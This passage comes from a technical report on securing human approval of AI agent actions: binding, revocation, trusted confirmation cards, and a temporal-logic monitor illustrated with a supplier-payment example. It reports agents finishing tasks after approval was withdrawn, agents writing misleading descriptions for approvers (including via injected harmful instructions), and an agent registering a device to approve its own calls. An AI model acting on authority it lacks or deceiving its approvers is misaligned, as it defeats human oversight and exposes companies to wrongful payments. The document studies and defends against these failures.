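Hossen audited 20 cases from public repositories by hand and examined 5,251 commits in their history. Of these, 542 changed at least one file in the authority set, and 296 of the 542 (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. A check on the approved file alone would have kept the approval in force after all 296. The result depends heavily on a few projects, and the share falls to 43.6% without the one that contributed most. Hossen chose the cases because they load other files, so the figure doesn't apply to deployments in general. All the commits were ordinary, with no attacker involved.

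An approval that covers the whole authority set would have expired on about one commit in ten, compared with one in twenty for the approved file alone. Where possible, Hossen recommends approving a complete snapshot of the repository and running exactly that snapshot, which also covers everything. This method doesn't suit a standing approval, because every later commit would cancel the approval.

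It is hard to determine which files belong to the set. Hossen asked two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to produce the approval record. They computed the hash correctly in 61 of 62 runs, and 59 records covered every audited file. However, 16 runs on the same deployment produced five different sets. Two of those runs produced records that left out all 42 files describing the cloud resources to be created, and nothing in these records distinguished them from the good ones. Only 24 of the 62 records matched the reference set exactly, or 40 if the reference for one case is the whole directory that its installation tool opens.

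Hossen concludes that the checking software should compute the hash and take the list of files from a source it can verify, such as the deployment tool's record of its own inputs. It could also cover whole directories, though this would cause some unnecessary requests. The agent's list would then be only a suggestion. In a test on local copies, he edited a configuration file that an approved file relied on. The edit passed a check of the approved file alone but failed a check of the whole set.

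### Revocation, "stop" and lost authority

The facts behind a payment can stay the same while the permission for it ends. This can happen in four ways, and a rule needs an event for each:

- **The officer revokes the approval.** The event revoke(r) cancels request r.
- **The user says "stop".** This should cancel every unused approval in the session, including grants, since the person is unlikely to remember what is outstanding.
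- **The company changes its policy.** If the limit falls from €5,000 to €300, the officer's approval of €420 should lapse. A looser policy need not cancel anything.
- **The approver loses authority.** The officer moves to another department before the agent uses the approval.

The rule then uses cancelled(a, r), which is true of an event if changed(a) or any of these four applies:

G(exec(a, r) → (¬cancelled(a, r) S confirm(a, r)))

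Under *Tool-Dispatch Finality* (2026), a draft internet standard, a session-wide approval also lapses if the destination is new or the number of agents the task has passed through changes.

People may disagree about whether an approval should still count after the approver loses authority. Companies generally honour what an employee signed while entitled to sign it, and an auditor will judge the approval by the approver's authority at the time. But if the approver left because of suspected fraud, the company will want to stop the payments that have not gone out. Requiring the approver to have authority both when approving and when the payment is made seems the better default for payments, since it adds only one new request when the approver lost authority for an innocent reason.

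Software should not guess that an ambiguous "ok" is an approval, but it can safely treat "wait, hold on" as a cancellation, because a mistake only means asking the user again. A model can therefore check the user's messages for signs of a stop even where the rule lets only a person approve. This would have helped with a message like "Stop don't do anything", which a check that matches only the exact message "stop" would miss.

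Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a general condition called commit-time authorization. At the moment a service makes a change permanent, at least one complete justification must authorize that exact change. The justification consists of an unrevoked approval, the facts it depends on, the completion of any earlier steps, a match between the approval and the request, and a valid path (for instance, nobody has cancelled the agent's branch of work).

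The justification must be complete because a check can otherwise combine parts of two approvals. Suppose the officer approves the payment under R-31 while Halden's account ends in 7710. The account changes to 3095, and a manager approves the same call under R-32 but then revokes that approval. No unrevoked approval now covers the current account. But a check that tests separately for an unrevoked approval and for an approval given for the current account would still pass, because R-31 meets the first condition and R-32 meets the second. This faulty check is ∃r live(r) ∧ ∃r current(r), and the correct one is ∃r (live(r) ∧ current(r)). Santos-Grueiro found this error only in cases constructed for the purpose.

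The more basic failure has occurred in real products. One collection of 17 security advisories covers flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In five of them, an approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the software ran. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the problem is.

He also tested whether agents notice when their authority ends. Five models worked on 18 tasks with instructions that permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the software withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The table shows how often each model finished the task anyway, with no check to stop it.

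| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider declined some of the tasks. The first column is partly a result of the design, because in 22 of the 36 cases the agent could not discover the change without a notice or a status tool. The other columns are more informative. The three stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol routinely checked the status on its own initiative.

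A notice can also come too late. In LangChain's approval step, the model requests a change, a person approves it later, and the software runs it without checking again. The model has no turn in between. Santos-Grueiro altered the approval or the record during that interval in 23 runs, and all 28 resulting writes went through without authority. When he added a check at execution, it refused all 28 writes in matching runs. This confirms that the check works as designed, but the service and the scoring applied the same rule.

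In one case, an approval was cancelled without any outside change. All five models proposed two edits to the same record in one message, and both edits were approved for version 7. The first edit created version 8, which cancelled the approval of the second. If any change to the supplier's record cancels an approval, paying the first of two approved instalments may cancel the approval of the second. The definition should therefore exclude the expected effects of actions that the officer approved together.

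After a cancellation, the agent needs to be told why. Zheng and colleagues blocked operations that had become unsafe and recorded how often four small models tried again. The models retried in 48.2% of cases when told only that the version had changed and shown a possibly outdated copy of the record, but in only 1.6% when told which condition had failed and its current value. The check blocks the retries either way, but fewer retries mean fewer requests for the officer.

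### The gap between the check and the effect

Suppose the monitor reads the supplier file, finds the account unchanged, and sends the payment 200 milliseconds later. If the bookkeeper's edit happens in between, the payment satisfies the rule but still goes to the wrong account. Checking later shortens the gap but cannot remove it while the check and the effect are separate steps.

Zheng and colleagues tested a check followed by a separate write. When they forced a change into the gap between the two, 45.5% of operations were unsafe, the same as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of operations with the separate check were unsafe. The gap is therefore a small risk for accidental changes but a large one if somebody can time a change to fall within it.

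A service can close the gap by enforcing a precondition. The request then says "do this only if the following is still true", and the service checks and acts in one indivisible step. In HTTP, the protocol of the web, a client can send an If-Match header with the version it last saw, and the server refuses the request if the version has changed. Kubernetes, which manages software on groups of machines, and Amazon's database DynamoDB have similar features. In an ordinary database, the condition can be part of the update:

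```
UPDATE invoices SET status = 'approved_for_payment'
WHERE id = 1041 AND status = 'pending' AND account_version = 12
```

If the account has reached version 13, the update changes no rows and the software knows that it must ask again.

The software has to supply the version number itself. Zheng and colleagues also let the model write the expected version into its proposal, and this allowed unsafe changes in 4.9% of decisions. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version, so the check passed. When the software used its own record of what the model had read, no unsafe change got through.

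A precondition protects only the facts it names. If-Match compares the version of the record, so in Santos-Grueiro's tests it accepted changes after someone had revoked the approval without changing the record. A condition on another table can also fail if another program is changing that table. In one test by Zheng and colleagues, the database was supposed to delete a file only if no other record referred to it. When another program was adding a reference at the same time, the deletion went through in all 100 trials. Requiring both programs to take the same lock first prevented this and added about 0.2 milliseconds.

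Approvals and payments are often handled by separate services, and then neither service can check both in one step. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation. Just before the action, the approval service checks that the approval still holds and issues a short-lived, single-use permit for the exact change, tied to the current version of the record. The receiving service uses up the permit as part of making the change. If the officer revokes the approval after the permit is issued, the change can still go through until the permit expires. This gap lasts at most the permit's lifetime plus a small allowance for differences between the two services' clocks. In tests on cloud machines, with 16 processes acting on separate records, a lifetime of 100 milliseconds was enough for over 95% of the changes, and 300 milliseconds for nearly all of them.

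Many actions have no such support. A mail server does not check whether the sender's approval is still valid, a shell command does not carry a version number for each file it touches, and a bank has no access to the company's supplier file. The company can reduce the risk by putting the facts into the call. If the payment order includes the account number ending 7710, a later edit to the file cannot redirect the money, and the worst likely outcome is a payment to an account that Halden has just stopped using. For email, the software can save a list of addresses instead of the name of the mailing list.

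A revocation can still arrive too late if it comes between the check and the payment. If this gap is 200 milliseconds, the agent makes 60 payments a day and a relevant change happens once a day at a random time, a change would fall in the gap about once in 20 years. This estimate fails if the machine stalls during the gap, for example because it goes to sleep. The software should therefore measure the gap and repeat the check if more than a second or so has passed.

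## What the person was shown

The checks described so far compare the approved call with the dispatched call, or the state of the world at approval with its state at dispatch, but they do not cover what the officer read. Suppose Halden Paper's account still ends in 7710, but the agent copies a wrong number from an email, proposes pay(Halden Paper, account ending 3095, €420, 1041), and describes the request as "Pay Halden's invoice 1041, €420, to their usual account". The officer agrees, and two minutes later the software dispatches exactly the call that the agent proposed. The action digests match, the approval is fresh and unused, and nothing has changed since the officer gave it. The money still goes to the wrong account because the description the officer approved was false.

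In many products the agent writes that sentence. One version of the instructions for OpenAI's Codex tells the model to include a short question for the user when it wants to run a command outside its sandbox. Sending the question to the officer's phone does not help if the agent still writes it. As Kodathala and colleagues put it, the officer then approves a description rather than an action. In their audit of agent runtimes, every runtime with structured arguments left the developer to decide what to display, and the developer may well show whatever text the agent provided.

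Some displays show the same thing for different actions. In the form mode of the Model Context Protocol, the server behind a tool writes the message, and the user's software passes it on unchanged. Kodathala and colleagues sent two payments through this mode, one of 10 to one account and one of 10,000 to another. The two confirmation requests were byte-for-byte identical, and both payments ran after an "accept". The protocol's specification already includes advice to use its web-page mode for sensitive interactions, so the result is more a reason to follow that advice than a flaw in the protocol.

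### What you see is what you sign

Digital signatures raised the same problem in the 1990s. A person who signs a contract on a computer reads words on a screen, but the signature covers a sequence of bytes. In 1998, the cryptographers Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" for the requirement that the words on the screen match the signed bytes.

Strong cryptography cannot guarantee that people see what they are signing, because it protects the data and not how the screen displays it. Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, warn that a faulty or manipulated computer can make people liable for something they never meant to sign, or release them from something they did. They consider signing on a general-purpose computer untrustworthy in principle, because it is extremely difficult to establish that the machine is working correctly. Their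 method applies directly only to plain text in basic ASCII, and richer formatting would need a specially defined layout language. This limit matters less for an approval screen, because a payment request needs very little formatting.

The phrase itself is slightly wrong. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, object that nobody ever sees the bits they sign, only one of many possible representations of them. They replace the slogan with a condition on two displays:

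F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

F_S turns the document's bytes into what the signer sees, F_V turns the same bytes into what a person checking the signature sees, and ≡ means the two have the same meaning. The condition must hold whenever anyone checks the signature, on any system. The two displays need not look alike. An order sent by fax is still valid if the recipient's copy is blurry, provided the copy is complete and unambiguous.

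A confirmation rule needs this condition for the auditor who later opens the approval record. It also needs a second one, because the first recipient of an approved call is a program that executes it. What the officer sees therefore has to match what the call will do. Let R(a) be a card that trusted software generates from the call a, and let shown(r, c) be true of an event in which that software displays the content c for request r. For every action a and request r, the rule becomes

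G(exec(a, r) → O(confirm(a, r) ∧ O shown(r, R(a))))

Before dispatch, the monitor regenerates the card from the call and checks the trace for a display entry with the same content. In the example, the trace contains only the agent's sentence, so the monitor blocks the payment.

How well the rule works depends on R. A card that lists the payee and the amount but no account number would be the same for the account ending 7710 and the one ending 3095, so the officer could not have caught the error. Kodathala and colleagues therefore require that different calls always produce different cards, and they check this with automated tests. In one of their simulations, the approver read the main fields but sometimes missed a difference, at assumed error rates. When the card showed only the payee and amount, 20% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 6% when it showed every argument. In both cases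 the software bound the approval to the whole call, so with the shorter card the approval covered arguments the person could not see.

Their own card follows rules that a company could copy. The heading lists every recipient, account, web address and file path in the call, and the card notes when one of them is new. Each value appears with its type. The software marks characters that would otherwise be invisible and limits the length of each value, with a button to expand it. The agent's explanation sits in a closed box with the label "untrusted". For the Halden payment, the difference might look like this:

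| | Text from the agent | Card generated from the call |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Pay Halden's invoice 1041 | PAY €420.00 to account ending 3095 |
| Account | Their usual account | Ending 3095, no earlier payment to it |
| Payee | Halden | Halden Paper, supplier S-0088 |

### Consent Integrity

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, brings the signing requirement to agents under the name Consent Integrity. A system has this property if four conditions hold for every action with serious consequences:

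1. Trusted software computes what the person sees from the action itself, and never from the agent's description.
2. The display includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data goes, whether the action reads passwords or other credentials, and whether it destroys something for good. This applies even when a command contains those facts only in encoded form.
3. The agent can neither draw on the display nor answer in the person's place.
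4. No other action runs under the consent that the person gave.

The first two conditions concern the content of the display. The third requires a channel that the agent cannot write to, and the fourth binds an approval to one exact action.

Weng sees two differences between confirming an agent's action and signing a cryptocurrency transaction. First, a hardware wallet, a small device that holds an account's keys, shows each transaction on its own screen because the computer it is plugged into may be compromised. With an agent, the component that may be compromised also writes the summary. Second, an agent's action can be harder to understand. A wallet transaction needs little decoding, whereas a shell command may run a script that fetches another program.

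The second condition is an ideal, because no software can work out the effect of every command. Weng's weaker version depends on an analyzer, the program that inspects actions. The display must include every relevant fact that the analyzer can soundly extract. If the analyzer cannot classify something, the display must mark it as uninspectable or high-risk. This is meant to prevent silent approval bypasses, in which a dangerous action runs after the person approves it without seeing either the danger or a warning that the software could not inspect the action.

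This version is achievable, but even a useless system can satisfy it. An analyzer that recognized nothing would mark every command as uninspectable, so it would never let one through silently. Any claim that a system has this property therefore has to include a measurement of how often the display contains anything informative.

### What the analyzer misses and what it cannot explain

Weng built the analyzer, the display generator and the binding check in about 500 lines of Python. The prototype omits the parts that would stop the agent from acting by another route or reaching the display, and Weng assumes that those parts work. The tests used two public catalogues that other people had written for other purposes.

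The first lists ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, from which Weng derived 1,330 abusive commands. The prototype flagged 90.0% of them and silently passed the other 133 (10.0%). Most of these seem minor. In 85 cases the command wrote to a temporary folder, which the prototype does not treat as outside the agent's workspace. In 19 it wrote a file inside the workspace that could do harm only at a later step, and 8 were harmless operations such as creating a folder. The remaining 21, or 1.6% of the total, used features of trusted programs that the analyzer did not recognize.

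The second catalogue contains 28,798 examples of normal use, covering 6,503 tools. The prototype marked 87.0% of these examples as uninspectable, nearly always because the tool was not on its trust list, which names the tools whose commands may run without a prompt. In all, it asked for approval of 95.9% of the examples. If an agent ran 200 commands a day drawn from this catalogue, its user would get about 190 prompts. Real sessions would probably produce fewer, because the catalogue gives rarely used tools as much space as common ones, and people mostly use common tools.

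Every silent pass went through a trusted program, so removing programs from the trust list would reduce the 10.0% but push the share of uninspectable commands towards 100%. Adding programs would spare the user many prompts but give an agent more programs it could misuse without anyone being asked. Weng concludes that software which only inspects commands before they run can adjust this trade-off but cannot avoid it.

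A prompt is also no evidence of danger, because the prototype asked for confirmation of 90.0% of the abusive commands and 95.9% of the ordinary ones. An explicit reason is more useful, since the prototype named a specific danger for about 30% of the abusive commands and, if the two kinds of warning don't overlap, about 9% of the ordinary ones. But it labeled 60% of the abusive commands and 87% of the ordinary ones "uninspectable". A person who learned from experience would start ignoring that label, and most of the time that would be the correct decision.

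Better analysis can improve both figures, or improve one without making the other much worse. Weng reduced silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0% by extending the analyzer to recognize writes outside the workspace and more ways of reading credentials. Finer trust lists should also help. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the automatic reviewer in Codex, recommends exempting precise commands such as "cargo test", which runs a program's tests, and warns against exempting everything that starts with "python" or "curl". A precise prefix separates ordinary use from misuse better than a tool's name does, but somebody has to write and maintain the prefixes.

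The prototype did much better on Weng's own test set, where it explained or flagged all 22 malicious cases and interrupted none of ten harmless workflows. Weng advises against relying on these results, because the same person wrote the test set and the analyzer. An earlier version had also scored perfectly on its own tests while letting common abuses through.

The conflict is mostly a problem for agents with access to a command line. The call pay(Halden Paper, account ending 7710, €420, 1041) already contains most of what the officer needs, and a company with a dozen such tools can write a good card for each. In the system by Kodathala and colleagues, every tool declares its arguments and their types in advance, and the software refuses a call with an undeclared argument. If a tool has no declaration, the software always asks for confirmation and marks the card to show this. Agents that use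 a web browser are an intermediate case, since the meaning of a click depends on the page. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies Consent Integrity to such an agent by generating the card from the action that the browser will perform, refusing by default, and tying execution to the card even if the page changes. Its benchmark has 24 scenarios and uses a simulated person to confirm.

### What the proof assumes about the reader

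The proof that Kodathala and colleagues checked in Tamarin specifies the role of the display. In their model, the agent chooses every call and every word of its explanation, sees every reply from the approval software, and can send any message. The proof assumes that the person decides from the card's trusted fields and not from the agent's explanation, that nobody else can register a signing device for that person (closed enrollment), and that the page showing the card is honest. Some of the conclusions don't need all three assumptions.

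| Conclusion | Assumptions needed |
|---|---|
| Each approval leads to at most one execution | None |
| If a call runs, the person's device signed its digest | Closed enrollment |
| Anyone with the public key can verify that the device signed this exact digest | Closed enrollment |
| If a call runs, the person approved that call beforehand | All three |
| If an outsider's check of the record succeeds, the person approved that call | All three |

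Tamarin's counterexamples show which failure each assumption rules out.

Without closed enrollment, the agent can register a device in the name of someone who has none and approve its own calls. Then even the conclusions about signatures fail. A one-time registration code prevents this if it reaches the officer by a route the agent cannot use.

A deceptive page can show the officer one request and have the phone sign another, because a standard passkey (a signing key stored on a phone or computer) signs its input without displaying it. The signature is still genuine and the call that runs is the one the phone signed, but the officer never saw that call. Only the company or supplier that runs the page can prevent this.

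When Kodathala and colleagues removed the first assumption, which is about the reader, the counterexample was a worse version of the Halden mistake. The explanation described a payment of 5 to one recipient, but the call paid 500 to another, and the person approved the call because of the explanation. The device still signed the digest of the real payment, so an auditor's check of the record would succeed. This is the liability problem Josang and Alfayyadh described, since the officer's valid signature would be on a payment they never agreed to.

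A company can only encourage officers to read the trusted fields, for example by changing the layout. Kodathala and colleagues estimated how much reading them matters by testing simulated approvers on 609 pairs of a user's task and a harmful instruction from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents. The agent described the user's task while requesting the harmful action. When the approver compared what it saw with the task, the harmful action succeeded in 54% of cases with the agent's text and in 3% with a generated card. All of that 3% came from actions that the policy allowed without asking. But when the approver believed the agent's text whenever it was visible, the rate stayed at 54% even with the card. Removing the agent's explanation from the card reduced it to 5%.

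This is an argument for leaving the explanation out. But the card alone cannot show why the agent is doing something, and an officer who sees a new account number has good reason to want to know. A company could show the explanation only after the officer has opened the details of the call. The simulated approvers are simple programs, so neither choice has been tested on people here.

### Fifteen models as approvers

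Some products already let a model answer approval requests, and Kodathala and colleagues used such approvers to compare the two kinds of display. They tested 15 models from nine companies, choosing each company's newest releases on the day of the test, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model saw the user's original request and one proposed action, and was told to approve only what the user had asked for. There were 23 harmful actions and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly unusual. Each model judged every action from the agent's description alone, from a generated card with the agent's explanation, and from the card alone. Each combination was run four times, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

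The models' catch rate was 0.30 when they saw the agent's description and 0.98 when they saw the card. Individual models' rates ranged from 0.13 to 0.52 with the description and from 0.90 to 1.00 with the card. In one case, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent's call also copied in an outside address that its description left out. In one run of the test, all 15 models approved the call when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card.

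The average of 0.30 depends heavily on which harmful actions the researchers included. For three of the eight kinds, the description contained no clue and the models caught none. For another kind, the description happened to repeat a suspicious web address, and they caught 96%. The more reliable finding is that even a careful approver cannot catch something that is missing from the text it is shown. In one instance, a harmful and a harmless request had exactly the same description, so no approver could have told them apart.

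The models refused no harmless requests when shown the description, but refused 16% of them when shown the card, with rates for individual models ranging from 0% to 39%. Most of these refusals came from the test's design. To avoid using real content, the researchers had filled message bodies with placeholder text, which appeared on the card but not in the description. The models gave the placeholder as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those 88 the rate would have been about 2%. The placeholders cannot explain the catch rate, which would still be 0.92 if every refusal that mentioned one counted as a miss. Even so, a card that shows more gives the approver more to object to, and a real message body can also contain something odd but harmless.

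These models mostly behaved as the first assumption of the proof requires. Removing the agent's explanation from the card changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. The hardest cases on the card were those where the agent had replaced a value with a plausible alternative, and the models caught 88% of them.

The test is evidence about what the displays contain, but much weaker evidence about how officers read them, because a model reads the whole card every time and an officer may not, especially late in the day. The researchers also built the 34 actions by hand, and they have an interest in showing that their own card works.

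### A faithful display and an understood one

A display is faithful if it accurately represents the call that will run. It is understood if the person who reads it could say what the call will do and whether that is acceptable. Software can check faithfulness by comparing the displayed content with R(a), but no event in the trace records whether the person understood it. Weng explicitly leaves comprehension out and compares the mechanism to a hardware wallet, which guarantees only what appears on the screen.

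In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four approval interfaces on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, with 20 assigned to each interface. Every participant judged 12 requests from an agent, six legitimate and six unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Interface | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
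|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | The description and the call's arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | Also the user's original restriction and every earlier event, in order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
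| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organized around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People who saw the exact arguments still approved 43.3% of the unsafe requests. Poor reading does not explain all of these approvals, because two thirds of the unsafe requests were harmful only in light of earlier steps. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", but the agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted and the auditor is an approved recipient. The card for this call would be accurate, but it would not show that the file contains what the user wanted to keep back. The exact-arguments interface also did not repeat the user's restriction.

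Results from the last two interfaces are better evidence about understanding, because the screen showed everything a reviewer needed. Participants still approved about a third of the unsafe requests with the log and a quarter with the ledger. They also got roughly one in five comprehension questions wrong.

The ledger shows the user's restriction at the top, in its original wording, followed by the exact action and the relevant earlier events. Just above the buttons, one sentence states the combined effect, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the events behind that sentence. The sentence doesn't state whether the action breaks the restriction, so the reviewer has to judge that.

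The order of the four interfaces is plausible, but the benefit of the ledger over the log is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. They did not preregister the analysis and describe it as exploratory. The difference between the conventional prompt and the two fuller displays is much larger, so most of the gain seems to come from showing the relevant facts at all.

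Fuller displays also take longer to review and lead people to refuse more legitimate requests. At the median times, an officer with 60 requests a day would spend about 16 minutes on them with the conventional prompt and 33 with the ledger. Suppose ten requests in 1,000 are harmful and the study's percentages carry over. Officers who moved from the conventional prompt to the ledger would then refuse about three more harmful requests and about 58 more legitimate ones. That is easy to justify for a payment of €42,000 but not for archiving old mail. The percentages probably would not carry over exactly, because half of the study's requests were unsafe, and people who rarely see a harmful request tend to pay less attention.

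Hossain and colleagues take the statement of the consequence from a monitor that tracks which files the agent built from which sources, without relying on the agent's account. In a separate test on 120 scripted violations, this monitor detected 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It also raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless cases. Like Weng's label "uninspectable", the "unknown" result keeps missing evidence from being taken as a sign of safety. But in the seven missed cases, a reviewer could have seen a confident statement that omitted the important part. The study with volunteers used only correct statements, and Hossain and colleagues say the necessary next study is one that shows people wrong or incomplete ones.

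A one-sentence summary can also hide too much. Some violations depended on a chain of several intermediate files, and participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing a small diagram of the chain in these cases. A record of the call and its history may also leave some questions unanswered. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied understood agents mainly through what they could see, and wanted to know whether they could undo an action and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. For the Halden payment, the card could state how long the bank allows for recalling a transfer, which the officer may need more than the supplier number.

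## The whole rule and a monitor that checks it

The trace cannot show whether the officer understood a card, but it can record everything else that the conditions so far depend on. For every action a and request r, those conditions combine into one formula:

```
G( exec(a, r) →
       ( ¬cancelled(a, r) S ( confirm(a, r) ∧ ( ¬cancelled(a, r) S shown(r, R(a)) ) ) )
     ∧ O≤D confirm(a, r)
     ∧ ¬Y O cites(r) )
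```

| Part of the formula | What it requires of a payment |
|---|---|
| shown(r, R(a)) | Trusted software displayed the card generated from this exact call |
| confirm(a, r) | A person with the authority to do so approved request r for this exact call, through a channel the agent cannot write to |
| Inner "¬cancelled S" | Nothing cancelled the request between the display and the decision |
| Outer "¬cancelled S" | Nothing cancelled the approval between the decision and the payment |
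| O≤D confirm(a, r) | The decision is at most D old |
| ¬Y O cites(r) | No earlier payment used the same request |

Binding has no row of its own because the same a appears in exec, confirm and shown.

The nesting in the first part prevents an approval from carrying over to a payment that has since changed. Suppose the officer approves a payment, the supplier's account changes, the software displays a new card, and the agent pays before the officer answers. A formula that tested separately for a recent approval and for no change since the last display would allow this payment. The nested formula blocks it because it requires a single decision with a valid display before it and no cancellation after it.

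The formula covers approvals of single calls. A company that issues grants would add an alternative after the arrow, satisfied by an unexpired grant whose pattern matches a and whose limits on number and total have not been reached.

### The monitor

A monitor for this formula does not have to reread the trace at every call. The value of O φ or φ S ψ at the current event follows from that event and the operator's value one event earlier:

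- O φ is true now if φ is true now, or if O φ was true at the previous event.
- φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true at the previous event.

For O≤D φ, the monitor stores the time when φ was last true. For the whole rule, it stores one small entry per open request. In the pseudocode, N puts a call into its normal form and R generates the card.

```
D = 600 seconds
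open = {}                      # request identifier → entry

on propose(a):
    r = new random identifier
    open[r] = { call: N(a), shown: no, approved_at: none }
    send r and the card R(N(a)) to the trusted display

on shown(r, card):
    if r in open and card == R(open[r].call):
        open[r].shown = yes

on decision(r, person, answer):
    if r in open and open[r].shown and person may decide on open[r].call:
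        if answer == reject:
            delete open[r]
        else if answer == approve and open[r].approved_at == none:
            open[r].approved_at = now

on cancel(event):
    for each r in open:
        if open[r].shown and event affects open[r]:
            delete open[r]

on dispatch(a, r):
    if r in open and open[r].approved_at != none
       and open[r].call == N(a)
       and now - open[r].approved_at <= D:
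        e = open[r]
        delete open[r]
        run e.call
    else:
        refuse and state the reason

from time to time:
    delete every open[r] approved more than D ago
```

The dispatch step deletes the entry before it runs the call, so a retry after an error cannot reuse the approval. Like Agenra's core, the monitor has to handle one event at a time.

The monitor can delete an entry once the agent uses it, the officer rejects it, something cancels it, or its window passes. It needs no list of used requests, because only a new proposal creates an entry and every proposal gets a new identifier. Deleting an entry too early is also safe, since a missing entry leads to a refusal. The software can drop requests that nobody has answered for a day, and losing all entries in a restart causes extra requests but no unapproved payments. The monitor's memory use depends on the number of open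 requests, not the length of the session. An auditor still needs the full log, but the monitor never reads it.

This monitor is slightly stricter than the formula. It allows only payments that satisfy the formula, but it blocks a few that the formula would permit. Under the formula, an officer could revive an expired request by approving it again, and a second click would restart the clock. The monitor ignores the second click, and the agent has to make a new request after an expiry or a cancellation.

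This kind of formula cannot express some limits. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, notes that past-time logic over true-or-false statements cannot add up numbers, so a limit on a rate over a rolling window needs a richer logic. A cap of €10,000 in any hour has the same problem, but the program can check it by keeping a list of the last hour's payments and adding them up.

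### Five attempted payments

This example uses a 600-second window and a session with two suppliers, Acme and Birch. The software displays a correct card just before each decision, so the table omits the proposals and the cards.

| Time | Event | Monitor's answer | Approvals held afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 s | The officer approves R-1, €200 to Acme | | R-1 |
| 60 s | The agent tries to pay €200 to Acme under R-1 | Allows | None |
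| 65 s | The agent tries the same payment again under R-1 | Refuses | None |
| 70 s | The agent tries to pay €2,000 to Acme under R-1 | Refuses | None |
| 130 s | The officer approves R-2, €1,900 to Birch's account | | R-2 |
| 200 s | Birch's account on file changes | | None |
| 210 s | The agent tries to pay €1,900 to Birch's old account under R-2 | Refuses | None |
| 320 s | The officer approves R-3, €1,900 to Birch's new account | | R-3 |
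| 920 s | The window for R-3 ends | | None |
| 1,000 s | The agent tries to pay €1,900 to Birch's new account under R-3 | Refuses | None |

The simplest rule, G(pay → O confirm), would have allowed all five attempts, because the officer confirmed something at 40 s. Adding the conditions one at a time gives these results:

| Attempt | Simplest rule | + binding | + single use | + freshness | + invalidation |
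|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 65 s | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 70 s | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 210 s | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| 1,000 s | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Payments allowed | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Money paid | €6,200 | €4,200 | €4,000 | €2,100 | €200 |

The counts in the middle columns depend on the order in which the conditions are added. If single use came before binding, it would block the attempts at both 65 s and 70 s, because both cite R-1, and adding binding would then change nothing in this trace. Binding would have mattered if the agent had tried to pay €2,000 at 50 s, while R-1 was still unused. The attempts at 65 s, 210 s and 1,000 s each break exactly one condition.

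The refusal at 1,000 s is the only one that blocks a payment the company probably wants to make. The details are right and nothing has changed since the officer approved them, but the approval is 680 seconds old. The officer has to approve again, so Birch gets its money a little later.

### Refusing a call or detecting a violation afterwards

An auditor can apply the same formula to the log after the session. If the company had enforced only the simplest rule, the audit would flag four of the five payments, worth €6,000. A single violation makes the whole formula false, so the audit should evaluate the part inside G at every event and list each event where it fails. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) checks agents' tool calls offline in this way on two existing benchmarks, using a temporal logic that covers time limits and data.

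Only refusal keeps the money in the account, but the monitor has to decide at once with the information it has. If the notice of Birch's new account reaches the monitor at 215 s instead of 200 s, the monitor allows the payment at 210 s. An audit that uses the time of the edit would find the violation. An audit that starts from the bank statement can also find payments that never went through the monitor, for example because somebody connected the agent to the bank by a second route.

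The two methods also fail differently. A false alarm in an audit takes the auditor a few minutes to check, whereas a wrong refusal delays a payment and sends the officer another request, and a monitor that crashes stops all payments. Detection alone may be enough for archiving mail, because the user can move it back. For payments, the company should both refuse in real time and audit, which adds little work because both use the same log and formula.

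### An agent that never acts

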